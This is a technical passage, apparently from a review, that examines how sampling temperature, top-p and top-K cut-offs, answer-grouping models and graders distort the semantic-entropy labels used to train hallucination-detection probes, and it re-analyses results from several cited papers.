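| GSM8K | 78% | 4% |

On TriviaQA, semantic entropy was no higher at temperature 1.4 than at 0.3 for about three-quarters of the questions. Song and colleagues attribute such results to semantic entropy taking only a few distinct values. A question that gets the same answer every time scores 0 at both temperatures, and a tie counts against the score. Random variation also matters. Take the question with two one-token answers, whose probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 increases the true entropy from 0.07 to 0.33, but comparing ten answers sampled at each temperature shows an increase only about 60% of the time.

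Song and colleagues consider a score good if it rises with temperature. Their own measure, Inv-Entropy, rose between temperatures 0.3 and 1.4 on 76% to 94% of the questions. This test isn't entirely fair because, as the painter example shows, the true entropy of an answer can fall with temperature, and an accurate estimate should then fall too. The percentages are also rough, since many are multiples of 1/98 or 1/97, which suggests about a hundred questions per dataset.

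For labels, the most useful information in the table is that temperature affects questions unevenly. A uniform rise would leave best-split labels unchanged, but here some questions rose and others stayed the same, which can change the labels. The shares don't show how many labels would differ, because they reflect only the direction of each change, not its size.

### Choosing a temperature

Temperature can be fitted to data instead of copied from an earlier paper. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) choose the single temperature at which the model's token probabilities best fit the reference answers in a calibration set. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on questions with short answers. They report that the fitted temperature improved calibration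 (the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy) and made semantic entropy better at separating right answers from wrong ones. It outperformed fixed settings such as 0.5 and methods that fit a separate temperature to each token.

They explain the last result by saying that a flexible method uses its flexibility on filler words, which are frequent but carry little meaning, and that a method with a single adjustable number can't do this. In one of their examples, they ask the model whose servant Launcelot Gobbo is in a Shakespeare play, and at temperature 0.5 it is overconfident in its preferred answers.

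Using this method to produce probe labels requires reference answers, though only for the calibration set. It also changes what the labels measure, because the entropy describes a version of the model whose confidence has been adjusted to match its accuracy on similar questions. A researcher who wants to know how uncertain the unmodified model is would have to sample at temperature 1, while one who wants to predict errors may prefer the fitted temperature.

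Cao and colleagues' temperature sweep suggests that some teacher scores hardly depend on the temperature. With eight samples, the AUROC of their score, averaged over the seven models, was 0.926 on TriviaQA at temperature 0.25 and between 0.930 and 0.933 at temperatures from 0.5 to 1. On NQ it was highest at 0.5 (0.841) and lowest at 1 (0.829). But their score uses the sampled answers only as options in a multiple-choice question, so how often an answer appears doesn't directly affect the score. Semantic entropy is calculated from those frequencies, so it may depend more on the temperature.

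### Labels at one temperature, answers at another

In nearly all of these experiments, the sampled answers and the answer being judged were generated at different temperatures. McCabe and colleagues and Ciosek and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and judged an answer generated at 0.1. Ciosek and colleagues state that they tuned neither value because generation was expensive. Cao and colleagues sampled at 0.5 and judged the greedy answer (equivalent to temperature 0).

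If the served answer is greedy, the samples used to compute entropy need a higher temperature. Greedy decoding always gives the same answer, so sampling at the same temperature would give every question an entropy of 0. Entropy at a higher temperature measures how close the model was to answering differently. The greedy answer doesn't depend on that temperature, because rescaling the scores never changes which token ranks first.

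The mismatch is more serious for labels that record the model's error rate. In the dam example, the model is wrong 50% of the time at temperature 1, about 30% of the time at 0.5, and never with greedy decoding. A probe trained on the error rate at temperature 1 would predict a 50% risk for a greedy answer that is always right. A second question could have the same five probabilities, but with the right answer at 0.3. At temperature 1, it would have the same entropy as the first question and an error rate of 70%, but its greedy answer would always be wrong.

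### What top-p and top-K remove

Top-p and top-K sampling change the distribution before any samples are drawn, so drawing more samples doesn't reveal what the cut-offs removed. The table shows the effect of three published settings on the dam question, assuming that the rivers differ in a single token and that the temperature is applied before the cut-offs, as is usual.

| Settings | Used by | Rivers that can appear | Exact entropy |
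|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no cut-off | McCabe and colleagues | 5 | 1.24 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9, top-K 50 | Kossen and colleagues | 3 | 0.94 |
| Temperature 0.5, top-p 0.95, top-K 32 | Cao and colleagues | 2 | 0.58 |

With Kossen and colleagues' settings, the three most common rivers already reach a combined probability of 0.9, so the model can never output the other two. The loss of 0.30 nats is larger than the average shortfall of 0.22 nats from drawing only ten samples without a cut-off.

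Top-p also creates a sudden jump in entropy. If the more common of two answers has a probability of 0.90, a top-p of 0.9 keeps only that answer, and the entropy is exactly 0. If its probability is 0.89, top-p keeps both answers, and the entropy is 0.35. With ten samples and a threshold of 0.45, the first question would always be labelled "low", but the second would wrongly be labelled "high" about 30% of the time. In this case the cut-off makes the first question's labels more reliable by removing the uncertainty that caused the errors, but it treats two nearly identical questions very differently.

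Longer answers can lose much more probability. Top-p 0.9 can remove up to 10% at every token, so the answers still possible after 20 tokens might have held as little as 12% of the original probability (0.9²⁰). Much of what it removes may be odd phrasing, which shouldn't count as uncertainty anyway, but it can remove a rare name or date just as easily. Top-K matters less at these settings because it removes plausible tokens only when there are more than 32 or 50 at one step, and the entropy of such a question is usually far above the threshold with or without the removed tokens.

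### Errors the model repeats

Neither a larger sample nor a better estimator helps when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Suppose a share c of the wrong answers has an entropy of exactly 0, and so does a share d of the right ones. A confidently wrong answer ties with the right answers at 0 and ranks below all the others. Even if every remaining wrong answer ranked above every right one, the AUROC for detecting errors could not exceed

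1 − c(1 − d/2)

With d = 0.8, the ceiling is 0.95 if 9% of the wrong answers are confident and 0.74 if 43% are. Those are the lowest and highest shares in the *HACK* experiments described earlier, which counted high-certainty hallucinations on questions the model had the knowledge to answer. The ceilings are only illustrative, because high certainty in those experiments didn't require an entropy of exactly 0, but they show how much the ceiling can depend on errors that no estimator of semantic entropy can detect.

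The number of confident errors also depends on the sampling temperature. If a wrong one-token answer has a probability of 0.74 at temperature 1 and a single alternative has the rest, ten samples all repeat the wrong answer 5% of the time. At temperature 0.5, its probability is 0.89 and all ten samples repeat it 31% of the time, so the same mistake looks confident much more often.

Drawing a hundred answers instead of ten would reveal smaller amounts of uncertainty. If the model gives an answer with probability 0.98, at least one of ten samples will differ from it 18% of the time, and at least one of a hundred will differ 87% of the time. Detecting this slight uncertainty helps only if the model has more of it when it is wrong than when it is right, which is not the case when it has learned a falsehood as well as it has learned most facts.

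Other methods can detect some of the errors that semantic entropy misses. For the two Gemma models on NQ, where extra samples didn't help, Cao and colleagues' self-assessment score reached 0.841 and 0.820 with sixteen samples, while semantic entropy reached 0.728 and 0.710. Having the models compare their answers as multiple-choice options therefore helped identify some errors that answer frequencies alone did not reveal.

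Another approach is to reword the question. Song and colleagues had ChatGPT write nine paraphrases of each question and measured how the answers varied across them, which could reveal mistakes tied to one phrasing. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, Inv-Entropy detected errors with an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.79 on the five datasets, against 0.52 to 0.68 for semantic entropy. But Inv-Entropy also scores the answers differently, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain comes from the paraphrases. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every version of a question would also still look certain.

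## Experiments on the model that groups answers by meaning

Most of the experiments above varied the number of samples or the temperature and kept the grouping model fixed. A model that groups answers incorrectly adds its own error, and drawing more samples can increase that error.

### What one misjudged answer does to the entropy

Suppose ten sampled answers all mean the same thing. Correct grouping puts them in one cluster, and the entropy is 0. If the grouping model wrongly separates one answer, the entropy rises to 0.325 nats, the same as if the answering model had given a different answer once. If it wrongly separates two, the entropy rises to 0.500 nats when those two share a cluster and to 0.639 nats when they don't. With a threshold of 0.45 nats, either of these last two values changes the label from "low" to "high".

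Wrong merges lower the entropy. When clusters with shares a and b merge, it falls by

(a + b) × h(a/(a + b)), where h(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

If the grouping model put the Colorado and Columbia answers in the dam example into one group, the entropy would fall by 0.9 × 0.637 = 0.573 nats, from 0.898 to 0.325.

Suppose that all the answers mean the same, but one in ten has an odd wording that the grouping model matches with no other answer, not even another oddly worded one. Ten samples with one such answer give an entropy of 0.325 nats. A hundred samples with ten of them give 0.555 nats, which is further from the true value of 0.

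Kuhn and colleagues found an agreement rate of about 95% on CoQA. The remaining errors could still affect many questions, because grouping ten answers with the same meaning takes nine comparisons with the first one. If each comparison had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, 37% of questions with unanimous answers would get an entropy above 0. Real errors probably cluster on questions with awkward wording, so they would affect fewer questions but distort the entropy of each one more.

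### Wrong splits and wrong merges

The model sometimes puts answers with the same meaning in different groups because they are written differently. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, gives the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10", which mean the same but share almost no characters.

Extra detail causes larger errors. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, used semantic entropy to decide when a small model should pass a question to a larger one. Asked for the capital of Australia, the small model named Canberra almost every time, but several answers added invented history or statistics. The classifier correctly reported that these answers were not equivalent to the short one, which doesn't entail the invented claims. The entropy came out near its maximum because the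 rule for grouping answers requires them to match in every claim they make.

Refusals cause a similar problem. Lamb and colleagues checked how a large DeBERTa classifier had grouped short answers and found 94% of the grouping correct. Most errors were refusals in different words, such as "I am not sure, but...", that the classifier had split into separate clusters. Ten refusals worded in ten ways then produce a high entropy. This is wrong by the definition of semantic entropy, although it may help an error detector, since the model didn't have the answer.

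Wrong merges are likely when two answers share most of their words. For example, "The bridge opened in 1936" and "The bridge opened in 1937" differ in one digit. *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018) documents this weakness in four entailment models. On pairs containing antonyms, where the right label is always "contradiction", an average of about 87% of the errors were false entailments, which the paper attributes to high word overlap. Word overlap was also the largest identified cause of errors on one ordinary test set, at 28% of misclassified pairs. These models are older than DeBERTa, so the percentages don't carry over to it. Checking entailment in both directions does little to prevent these errors, because the overlap is the same either way.

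A grouping model can also make mistakes because it doesn't see the question. "Colorado" and "Colorado River" are the same answer to the question about the Boulder Dam, but a judge that hasn't seen the question would be right to separate them, since "Colorado" could mean the state. Showing the grouping model the question could fix this, but it can make a small classifier less accurate. When Pishehvar and colleagues wrapped each answer in a template with the question, the entailment probabilities fell even for nearly identical answers, and the entropy rose. They attribute this to the classifier's training, which hadn't included text in that format, and they switched the template off by default.

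### Chains of matches and the order of answers

True mutual entailment is transitive, so if A and B mean the same, and B and C mean the same, then A and C do too. A grouping model's judgments may not be. Suppose it judges "6 million" equivalent to both "5.9 million" and "6.1 million", but doesn't judge those two equivalent to each other. Of ten answers to a question about a city's population, four are "5.9 million", three are "6 million" and three are "6.1 million".

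The usual procedure compares each answer with the first member of each cluster, so the result depends on which answer comes first.

| First answer in the list | Clusters | Entropy | Chance in a random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 million | 7 and 3 | 0.611 | 40% |
| 6 million | 10 | 0 | 30% |
| 6.1 million | 6 and 4 | 0.673 | 30% |

With a threshold of 0.45, shuffling the same ten answers makes the label "low" 30% of the time and "high" 70% of the time.

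Clustering also needs a rule for answers that match two clusters. Cao and colleagues assign such an answer to the first cluster it matches. The pseudocode in *Propaganda AI* (2025) doesn't check whether an answer already belongs to a cluster, so an answer can move to a later cluster that it also matches. If the list of populations began with 5.9 million and then 6.1 million, the "6 million" answers would join the first cluster under Cao and colleagues' rule and the second under the pseudocode.

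*HEDGE* (2025), a hallucination detector for questions about images, removes the dependence on order by merging any answers that a chain of matches connects. In the population example, this gives one cluster and an entropy of 0 in every order. However, one wrong match can join two large clusters. In the dam example, wrongly matching one Columbia answer with one Colorado answer would lower the entropy from 0.898 to 0.325. Under the usual procedure, the same mistake would move at most one answer and lower the entropy to about 0.80. *HEDGE* adds a filter against merging contradictory answers.

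### Entailment classifiers and their thresholds

A DeBERTa-type classifier outputs probabilities for entailment, neutral and contradiction, which the experimenter has to turn into a yes or no on entailment. One rule takes the most probable class. Pishehvar and colleagues instead require the entailment probability to exceed 0.5 in both directions. A pair with probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 counts as entailment under the first rule but not under the second. They did not vary the 0.5 threshold and suggest testing it in future work.

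Cao and colleagues use a much looser rule, which groups two answers if the classifier finds no contradiction in either direction. This solves the problem of the television service, because "1998" and "1 October 1998" don't contradict each other. But it also merges answers that are merely compatible. Asked why a company failed, a model might answer "too much debt" or "a lawsuit", and the rule would group the two if the classifier labeled the pair neutral.

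They also compared three sizes of DeBERTa, with eight samples per question and seven language models. The AUROC of their multiple-choice score changed by at most 0.001 on TriviaQA and 0.007 on NQ, where the larger classifiers weren't consistently better. A larger classifier therefore seems to improve that score little on short answers. The three classifiers may also make many of the same mistakes, which comparing them with each other can't reveal.

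For short answers, a classifier may not beat simple text matching. *Anchor and Check* (2026) compares methods that estimate reliability from agreement between answers. By default, it counts two short answers as the same only if their text matches exactly after normalization. Replacing this rule with a small entailment classifier lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method on TriviaQA and NQ, by 0.011 to 0.026. The ranking of the methods hardly changed, and the paper's own method beat semantic entropy with ten samples by 0.023 under both rules.

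The result covers one small classifier, and the paper presents it only as a robustness check. It is still a reason for caution when making entropy labels from one- or two-word answers, where paraphrases are few and wrong merges may do more harm than missed matches. According to the paper, a wrong merge can change the size of several clusters when entropy is computed over ten samples.

### Language models as judges

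A large language model can follow instructions about what counts as the same answer, which a fixed classifier can't. Kossen and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for their long answers, and Wang used two judge models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had to agree.

Requiring two judges to agree before merging answers reduces wrong merges but increases wrong splits. Suppose each judge wrongly merges 5% of different answers and wrongly separates 5% of equivalent ones, and their errors are independent. Together they wrongly merge 0.25% of different answers but separate 9.75% of equivalent ones, because either judge can block a merge. Among questions whose ten answers all mean the same thing, about 60% would then get an entropy above 0, compared with 37% for a single judge. Both effects are smaller if the judges often make the same mistakes. Wang reports no comparison with either judge alone.

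Wang's prompt could also cause splits. The judge is supposed to return 2 if the first answer entails the second, 1 if the second entails the first, and 0 if each entails the other. Equivalent answers satisfy all three conditions, so a judge that stopped at the first one would return 2, which doesn't count as a match.

The code that reads a judge's reply can also introduce errors. *Propaganda AI* uses GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and its code looks for the word "entailment" anywhere in the reply. A reply such as "this is not an entailment" would count as a yes.

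McCabe and colleagues compared several grouping methods with groups that people made by hand, using three measures of agreement that each have a maximum of 1. Pairwise agreement is the share of answer pairs for which the method and the people agree on whether the two answers belong together. The Fowlkes–Mallows index is based only on pairs grouped together, and is the geometric mean of the share of the method's pairs that the people also grouped and the share of the people's pairs that the method also grouped. Normalized mutual information measures how well one grouping predicts the other. McCabe and colleagues report results separately for S > 1 and S = 1, where S is apparently the number of acceptable meanings.

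| Grouping method | Fowlkes–Mallows (S > 1 / S = 1) | Mutual information (S > 1 / S = 1) | Pairwise agreement (S > 1 / S = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, mutual entailment | 0.84 / 0.86 | 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.84 / 0.80 |
| Small entailment classifier | 0.84 / 0.89 | 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.85 / 0.89 |
| Embeddings, density-based clustering | 0.87 / 0.88 | 0.68 / 0.60 | 0.82 / 0.79 |

The language model scores highest on mutual information and the small classifier scores highest on pairwise agreement, so no method is best on every measure.

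A model with these scores can still make errors that matter to the labels. In the dam example, wrongly separating one Colorado answer from the others changes the grouping of 5 of the 45 answer pairs. Pairwise agreement is then 0.89 and the Fowlkes–Mallows index 0.85, about as good as the scores in the table, but the entropy rises from 0.898 to 1.17. If all ten answers have the same meaning, wrongly separating one gives a pairwise agreement of 0.80.

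The 94% from Lamb and colleagues' audit is weak evidence of how well a language model would group answers by meaning. An entailment classifier formed the groups in that audit. A language model, Claude 4.5, only checked the finished groups, and Lamb and colleagues then reviewed its verdicts by hand. Researchers sometimes quote the figure as a measure of how reliable language-model judges are, as *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) does to defend its own judge.

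### Clustering by embeddings

Embeddings replace the judgment about each pair of answers with the distance between their vectors. Answers whose vectors lie close together form a cluster, and the experimenter sets the distance threshold.

Cao and colleagues tested this approach with embeddings from OpenAI, from the open-source model MPNet, and from the hidden states of the language model under study. On TriviaQA, the best embedding settings matched or came close to the entailment classifier. On NQ, the classifier's AUROC was 0.012 to 0.021 higher than that of the best embedding setting for all seven models. The best similarity threshold also depended on the dataset. For the Qwen models with MPNet embeddings, it was 0.6 on TriviaQA and generally 0.4 on NQ. K-means clustering did worse on NQ, with AUROC values between 0.72 and 0.79. It needs a fixed number of clusters, and using the same number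 for every question hides differences in how much the answers vary in meaning, which the entropy is supposed to measure.

In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) embed each answer together with its question and try every number of clusters from two to ten. Each cluster forms around one actual answer, its medoid. The method rejects a clustering if the answers in any cluster lie too far from their medoid on average. From the rest, it chooses one with compact, well-separated clusters, and stops adding clusters when the improvement levels off. The entropy calculation then weights each answer by the probability the model gave it.

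The experiments covered four models and five datasets, with ten samples at temperature 1. The method's AUROC for detecting wrong answers was higher than that of ordinary probability-weighted semantic entropy in 16 of the 20 model-dataset combinations, but the average gain was only 0.005, and the reported standard deviations are 0.02 to 0.04. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, the method did worse than ordinary semantic entropy for three of the four models, possibly because embeddings place different numbers close together.

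Part of the small gain may come from tuning. For each combination of model and dataset, Raveendran and colleagues searched 450 pairs of settings and kept the pair that best separated right answers from wrong ones in cross-validation. They describe no such tuning for the entailment baseline. The search needs answers already graded as right or wrong, and one of the main attractions of entropy labels is that they don't require grading.

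The method also has trouble when all the answers mean the same thing or all mean different things. It puts them in one cluster only if their embeddings are practically identical, and otherwise uses at least two, so nine answers of "Paris" and one of "It's Paris" can't have an entropy of 0. It also never gives every answer its own cluster, so ten answers with different meanings form at most nine clusters. The first problem matters more for probe labels, because questions with unanimous answers get an entropy that depends on phrasing.

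### What removing the grouping shows

In another experiment, Cao and colleagues skipped the grouping step and gave the model each sampled answer as a separate option in the multiple-choice question. On NQ with Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC fell from 0.846 to 0.778. Across the seven models, it fell by 0.055 to 0.111 on NQ and by 0.016 to 0.066 on TriviaQA. For three of the Qwen models on NQ, ungrouped options gave a lower AUROC than no sampled options. Qwen2.5-32B, for instance, scored 0.741 with ungrouped options and 0.785 when it judged only its own answer.

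The likely reason, which Cao and colleagues also give, is that equivalent options split the probability between them. If the model gives the Colorado a probability of 0.8 and four options name it, each might get only 0.2. The score is the probability of one option, so a confident answer can get a low score.

Entropy involves no such competition between options, so the size of the drop doesn't transfer to entropy labels. Without any grouping, each of ten answers would be its own cluster, so every question would have the same entropy of 2.303 nats and the labels would contain no information. A realistic alternative to a grouping model is exact text matching, the rule that came out ahead in *Anchor and Check*. The ablation doesn't test it, because it puts the raw answers into the question unchanged, presumably including repeats.

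Another of Cao and colleagues' results shows that their score depends only loosely on the groups. With Gemma-3-12B's own hidden states as embeddings, the AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.879 at every similarity threshold from 0.2 to 0.8, probably because the vectors for all the answers were so similar that every threshold merged them into one group. The multiple-choice score still works with one group, because the model can choose between its answer and "None of the above". The entropy over the groups would be 0 for every question, so a probe trained on it would have nothing to learn.

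### Long answers and specialized text

Nearly all of these experiments used short answers. Kossen and colleagues' short answers averaged about 15 characters and their long ones about 100. Each additional claim in an answer makes mutual entailment more likely to fail, as the Canberra example shows. Pishehvar and colleagues dealt with this by reducing each response to a short final answer, either a number or the last sentence, and grouping only that. This works for a question with one short answer, but no single sentence can represent a whole biography or summary.

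Small classifiers may process only part of a long answer. In some runs, *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) limited DeBERTa's input to 100 tokens for both answers together, shortening the longer answer first, which leaves a little under 50 tokens for each of two long answers. Kossen and colleagues' long answers would probably fit, but truncation would leave the same text from two paragraphs that differ only at the end, so the classifier would tend to merge them.

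In specialized text, it can be unclear how fine the groups should be. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of how patient descriptions affect medical answers, used a language model to group the answers by clinical meaning. Its instructions were to group answers that recommend the same drug or drug class, and to separate answers that recommend different drugs. These instructions conflict for atorvastatin and simvastatin, which are different drugs in the same class, the statins. If four of ten answers recommend atorvastatin, three simvastatin and three just "a statin", grouping by class gives an entropy of 0, while grouping by drug, with "a statin" as a separate group, gives 1.09 nats.

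The paper calls the grouping of open-ended answers "inherently underdetermined" and argues that semantic entropy needs only a reasonable grouping, not a uniquely correct one. In the statin example, however, both groupings are reasonable but lead to opposite labels. Depending on which labels it was trained on, a probe would learn either to flag uncertainty about the drug or to ignore it. The study was exploratory, and the paper leaves a larger check by medical experts to future work.

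## Experiments that changed the labels and retrained the probe

The experiments on sampling and grouping evaluated only the teacher score. Measuring how label errors affect a probe requires training the same probe on two sets of labels and comparing the results. Five papers do this in some form. Most change what the label measures or the method for grading answers, and only one changes the number of samples per label.

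### Three changes to the same entropies

Kossen and colleagues compared their best split with an even split, which labels half the training questions "high" and half "low". The two rules can label many questions differently. In the easier of the two toy training sets described earlier, the entropies were 0, 0, 0, 0.325, 0.898 and 1.359. The best split falls between 0.325 and 0.898, but the even split falls between 0 and 0.325, so the question with nine matching answers out of ten changes from "low" to "high". If more than half of the questions get ten matching answers, no threshold can divide the set evenly, because all of those questions have an entropy of 0.

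The best split did slightly better than the even split for Llama-2-70B with long answers, on the datasets the probes were trained on. Kossen and colleagues conclude that the probes aren't overly sensitive to the choice of split. This makes sense if most of the relabeled questions lie in the middle of the range, where labels from ten samples are unreliable with either split.

They also tried soft labels, passing each entropy through a sigmoid centered on the best-split threshold. Early results showed no improvement, and they went back to binary labels. The outcome may depend on the sigmoid's steepness, which they don't report. With a slope of 1 and the threshold at 1.13 nats, ten matching answers get a label of 0.24, the Boulder Dam question gets 0.44 and ten different answers get 0.76, so even the clearest cases have targets fairly close to 0.5. A very steep sigmoid makes the labels nearly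 binary again. The soft-target theorem doesn't apply in either case, because the entropies are biased.

The third change was to drop training questions between the 55th and 80th percentiles of entropy. This mildly improved results on long answers, even though it removes a quarter of the data. With 1,000 training questions, 750 remain, about 550 "low" and 200 "high" if the threshold lies inside the removed band. The filter did not improve the accuracy probes. This is weak evidence that it works by removing unreliable entropy labels, since a filter that merely left easier questions might have helped both kinds of probe. Kossen and colleagues found the filter unnecessary for Llama-3-70B, so the benefit isn't general.

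All three experiments used the same ten answers per question. They show that a probe tolerates some relabeling near the threshold, but they don't show how much it would improve with better entropies.

### The gap between the probe and its teacher

On questions from new datasets, Kossen and colleagues' probes detected errors less well than semantic entropy computed from ten fresh samples. The labels may not be the cause, because the probes also differ in several other ways from the semantic entropy they were trained to predict.

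The teacher samples ten answers to the test question, while the probe has only the hidden state from one answer or from the prompt. Even a probe trained on exact entropies would miss any uncertainty that a linear function of that hidden state can't express. The teacher needs no training data, so a change of dataset doesn't affect it, whereas the probe applies weights learned on other questions. The probe also has far more input features than training examples. Kossen and colleagues expect more training data to narrow the gap. They suggest using unlabeled text or questions written by another model, since entropy labels don't need reference answers.

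A probe trained on labels with random errors could even outperform its teacher. The teacher's score for each test question has random error because it comes from ten sampled answers. The probe is trained on thousands of labels, so much of their random error can average out, and its output for a test question involves no sampling. Since the probes did worse than the teacher, something other than random label error must account for a large part of the gap. Bias and grouping errors don't average out, but the teacher has them too. Only retraining the probe on entropies from more samples would show how much of the gap better labels could close, and Kossen and colleagues used ten samples throughout.

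### Four labels for the same hidden states

Cao and colleagues trained logistic regression probes on four kinds of label: GPT-4.1's judgment of whether the greedy answer was correct, semantic entropy binarized at the best split, and the binary and soft versions of their own multiple-choice score. They computed the entropies and multiple-choice scores from 16 sampled answers per question. They trained the probes on 70% of the TriviaQA questions and tested them in distribution on the remaining 30% and out of distribution on NQ.

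On TriviaQA, the soft-label probe performed about as well as the accuracy probe, which was trained on exactly what the test measured. On NQ, it did substantially better than both the accuracy probe and the semantic entropy probe. Cao and colleagues base these comparisons on Brier scores for Qwen2.5-32B. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). They present the probe results in graphs, without a table of values.

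The Brier score puts the semantic entropy probe at a disadvantage because the probe is trained to predict high entropy but scored on how well it predicts the probability that an answer is wrong. Suppose a test set has 100 questions, 40 of them with high entropy, and the model answers 16 of those 40 and 3 of the other 60 wrongly. A probe that outputs 1 for every high-entropy question and 0 for the rest identifies entropy perfectly. As a predictor of error, however, it is wrong on the 24 correct answers with high entropy and the 3 wrong answers with low entropy, so its Brier score is 0.27. Always predicting 0.19, the overall error rate, gives a better (lower) score of 0.154, even though the probe's AUROC for detecting errors is 0.77 and the constant's is 0.5. Changing the probe's outputs from 1 and 0 to 0.40 and 0.05, the actual error rates in the two groups, would lower its Brier score to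 0.125 without changing the ranking.

Before probe training, Cao and colleagues' teacher score is already closer to a probability of being right than semantic entropy is. For Qwen2.5-32B, its Brier score was 0.084 on TriviaQA and 0.160 on NQ, compared with 0.120 and 0.199 for semantic entropy rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Part of the soft-label probe's advantage therefore probably comes from the scale of its labels. The appendix also graphs the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

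The comparison between the soft and binary versions of the same score is cleaner because only the form of the label changes. Suppose the probe cannot distinguish ten training questions, seven with a score of 0.6 and three with a score of 0.3. A probe trained on soft labels learns to output their average, 0.51, while one trained on binary labels learns to output 0.7, the share of scores above the threshold. If the scores accurately estimate the chance of a correct answer, 0.51 is the right output.

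Comparing the four probes does not measure the effect of sampling error, because their labels record different things, and the two kinds of label based on sampled answers always used the same number of samples, temperature and grouping model.

### One graded answer against ten

Miftakhova and Zaytsev trained the same prompt-only probe either on a binary label from the greedy answer or on their soft label, the share of wrong answers among ten samples. The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors, with the binary label first and the soft label second.

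| Model | SQuAD | NQ | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.654, 0.692 | 0.628, 0.663 | 0.544, 0.625 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.770, 0.802 | 0.690, 0.712 | 0.581, 0.588 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.852, 0.857 | 0.790, 0.815 | 0.748, 0.748 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.739, 0.770 | 0.729, 0.741 | 0.601, 0.655 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.732, 0.780 | 0.702, 0.716 | 0.633, 0.633 |

The soft label never did worse than the binary label, and its average gain was 0.031 on SQuAD, 0.022 on NQ and 0.028 on HotpotQA. If the test questions were graded by their greedy answers, as the binary labels were, the binary probe was trained on the same quantity the test measured, yet it did worse on average.

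On HotpotQA, the binary and soft probes that read the prompt have the same AUROC to the last published digit for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E2B. So do three of the five pairs of probes that read the model's answer instead. Two probes trained on different labels would rarely rank 1,500 test questions so similarly, so each matching pair may be one result entered twice. The two ties between prompt probes also lower the average gain on HotpotQA.

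The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of label noise because it changes three things at once: the number of graded answers goes from one to ten, the decoding goes from greedy to random sampling, and the target goes from a class to a fraction. A probe trained on one randomly sampled answer per question would separate the last two changes from the first, but Miftakhova and Zaytsev didn't train one.

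Soft labels did not consistently help probes that read the finished answer. On SQuAD, they raised the AUROC by 0.047 for Qwen2.5-3B and lowered it by 0.013 for Gemma-4-E2B. This is plausible because the hidden state contains information about that particular answer, and the share of wrong answers among ten others is a less direct label for it.

Soft labels did much worse than binary labels in one case. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with ten options, the prompt probe for Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.744 with binary labels and 0.570 with soft labels. For Qwen2.5-3B, the values were 0.500 and 0.536, so the binary probe did no better than chance. Miftakhova and Zaytsev conclude that soft labels don't help when the answer is a single token, and they left soft labels out of their tests on yes-no questions. The mismatch between error rates at temperature 1 and greedy answers may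 contribute, but it doesn't obviously explain the 7B probe's loss of 0.17. Training may also have failed.

### Three, five and ten samples

Miftakhova and Zaytsev also retrained the soft-label probe for two models on HotpotQA, changing only the number of samples. The last two rows of the table repeat the main experiment's results for comparison.

| Label | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, 3 samples | 0.575 | 0.525 |
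| Soft, 5 samples | 0.582 | 0.538 |
| Soft, 10 samples | 0.591 | 0.583 |
| Main experiment, binary | 0.601 | 0.581 |
| Main experiment, soft, 10 samples | 0.655 | 0.588 |

More samples gave better probes, with a total gain of 0.016 for Llama-2-7B and 0.058 for Qwen2.5-7B. Miftakhova and Zaytsev call the gains modest but consistent.

The trend is uncertain. The two ten-sample rows should agree, but for Llama-2-7B they differ by 0.064, four times the gain from using ten samples instead of three. Some setting must have changed between the experiments, such as the layer or the data split. With 1,500 test questions, an AUROC near 0.58 also has a standard error of about 0.015, although the standard error of the difference between two probes tested on the same questions may be smaller.

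The pattern of the gains doesn't match sampling error either. The variance of an error-rate label is proportional to 1/N, so it should fall somewhat more between three and five samples than between five and ten. For Qwen2.5-7B, however, the gain from five to ten samples was three times the gain from three to five. Random variation in training could explain this, and repeating the training with different random seeds would show how large that variation is.

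If the binary row is comparable, a soft label from three or five samples trained a worse probe than a label from a single greedy answer. This is consistent with the theory, since the greedy label can be closer to what the test measures. But the mismatch between the ten-sample rows makes any comparison across the two experiments doubtful.

### Errors made by the grader

The labels above depend on a rule or model that decides whether each answer is correct. Replacing this grader changes the labels even when the answers stay the same, and can affect the probe much more than changing the number of samples does.

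Miftakhova and Zaytsev trained the same probe on six soft targets. When the target was the share of wrong answers among ten samples, the average AUROC was 0.795 on SQuAD and 0.741 on NQ. It fell to 0.547 and 0.582 when they replaced each right-or-wrong verdict with one minus the similarity between the embeddings of the answer and the reference answer. A wrong answer can be similar to the right one, as "Columbia" is to "Colorado", and a correct answer in a full sentence can be quite different from a one-word reference. Weighting the verdicts by the probability the model gave each answer changed the AUROC by only 0.017 on SQuAD and 0.001 on NQ.

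These numbers overstate how much better the first target is, because the rule that produced its labels also graded the test answers. A probe trained on those labels can score higher by reproducing the rule's mistakes, which a probe trained on similarities can't do.

Rules based on word overlap make predictable mistakes. ROUGE-L, for example, scores an answer by the longest sequence of words it shares with the reference, allowing gaps. If the reference is "the Colorado River", the wrong answer "the Columbia River" shares two of three words and scores 0.67, while the correct answer "Colorado" scores 0.5. No threshold can therefore accept the correct answer and reject the wrong one.

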